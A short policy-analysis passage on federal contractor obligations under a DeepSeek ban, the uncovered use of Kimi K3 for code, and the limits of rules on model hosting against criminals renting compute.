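A contractor building a benefits website for a civilian agency might use two models through an American cloud company, DeepSeek's to sort documents and Kimi K3 to write code. Under standard contract clauses, the contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it or its subcontractors have used DeepSeek on the work. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the contractor must report any use it finds within three business days and can't use DeepSeek on such contracts again.

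The order doesn't cover Kimi K3. If the contractor uses it only internally, the new purchasing clause normally doesn't apply either, even though code written by K3 ends up in a government system. A bill of materials might not show this, since the finished website contains the code but not the model. The agency would do better to review the code carefully, whether a person or a model wrote it.

A criminal who already has a copy of Kimi K3 could use a stolen credit card to rent sixteen chips and run it. Rules on buying, hosting or disclosing models would not stop someone who is already breaking the law. Making hosts liable wouldn't help unless Congress defined hosting broadly enough to include renting out a bare machine. A law could require American rental companies to verify their customers' identities, but the criminal could then rent the chips in a country without such a law.
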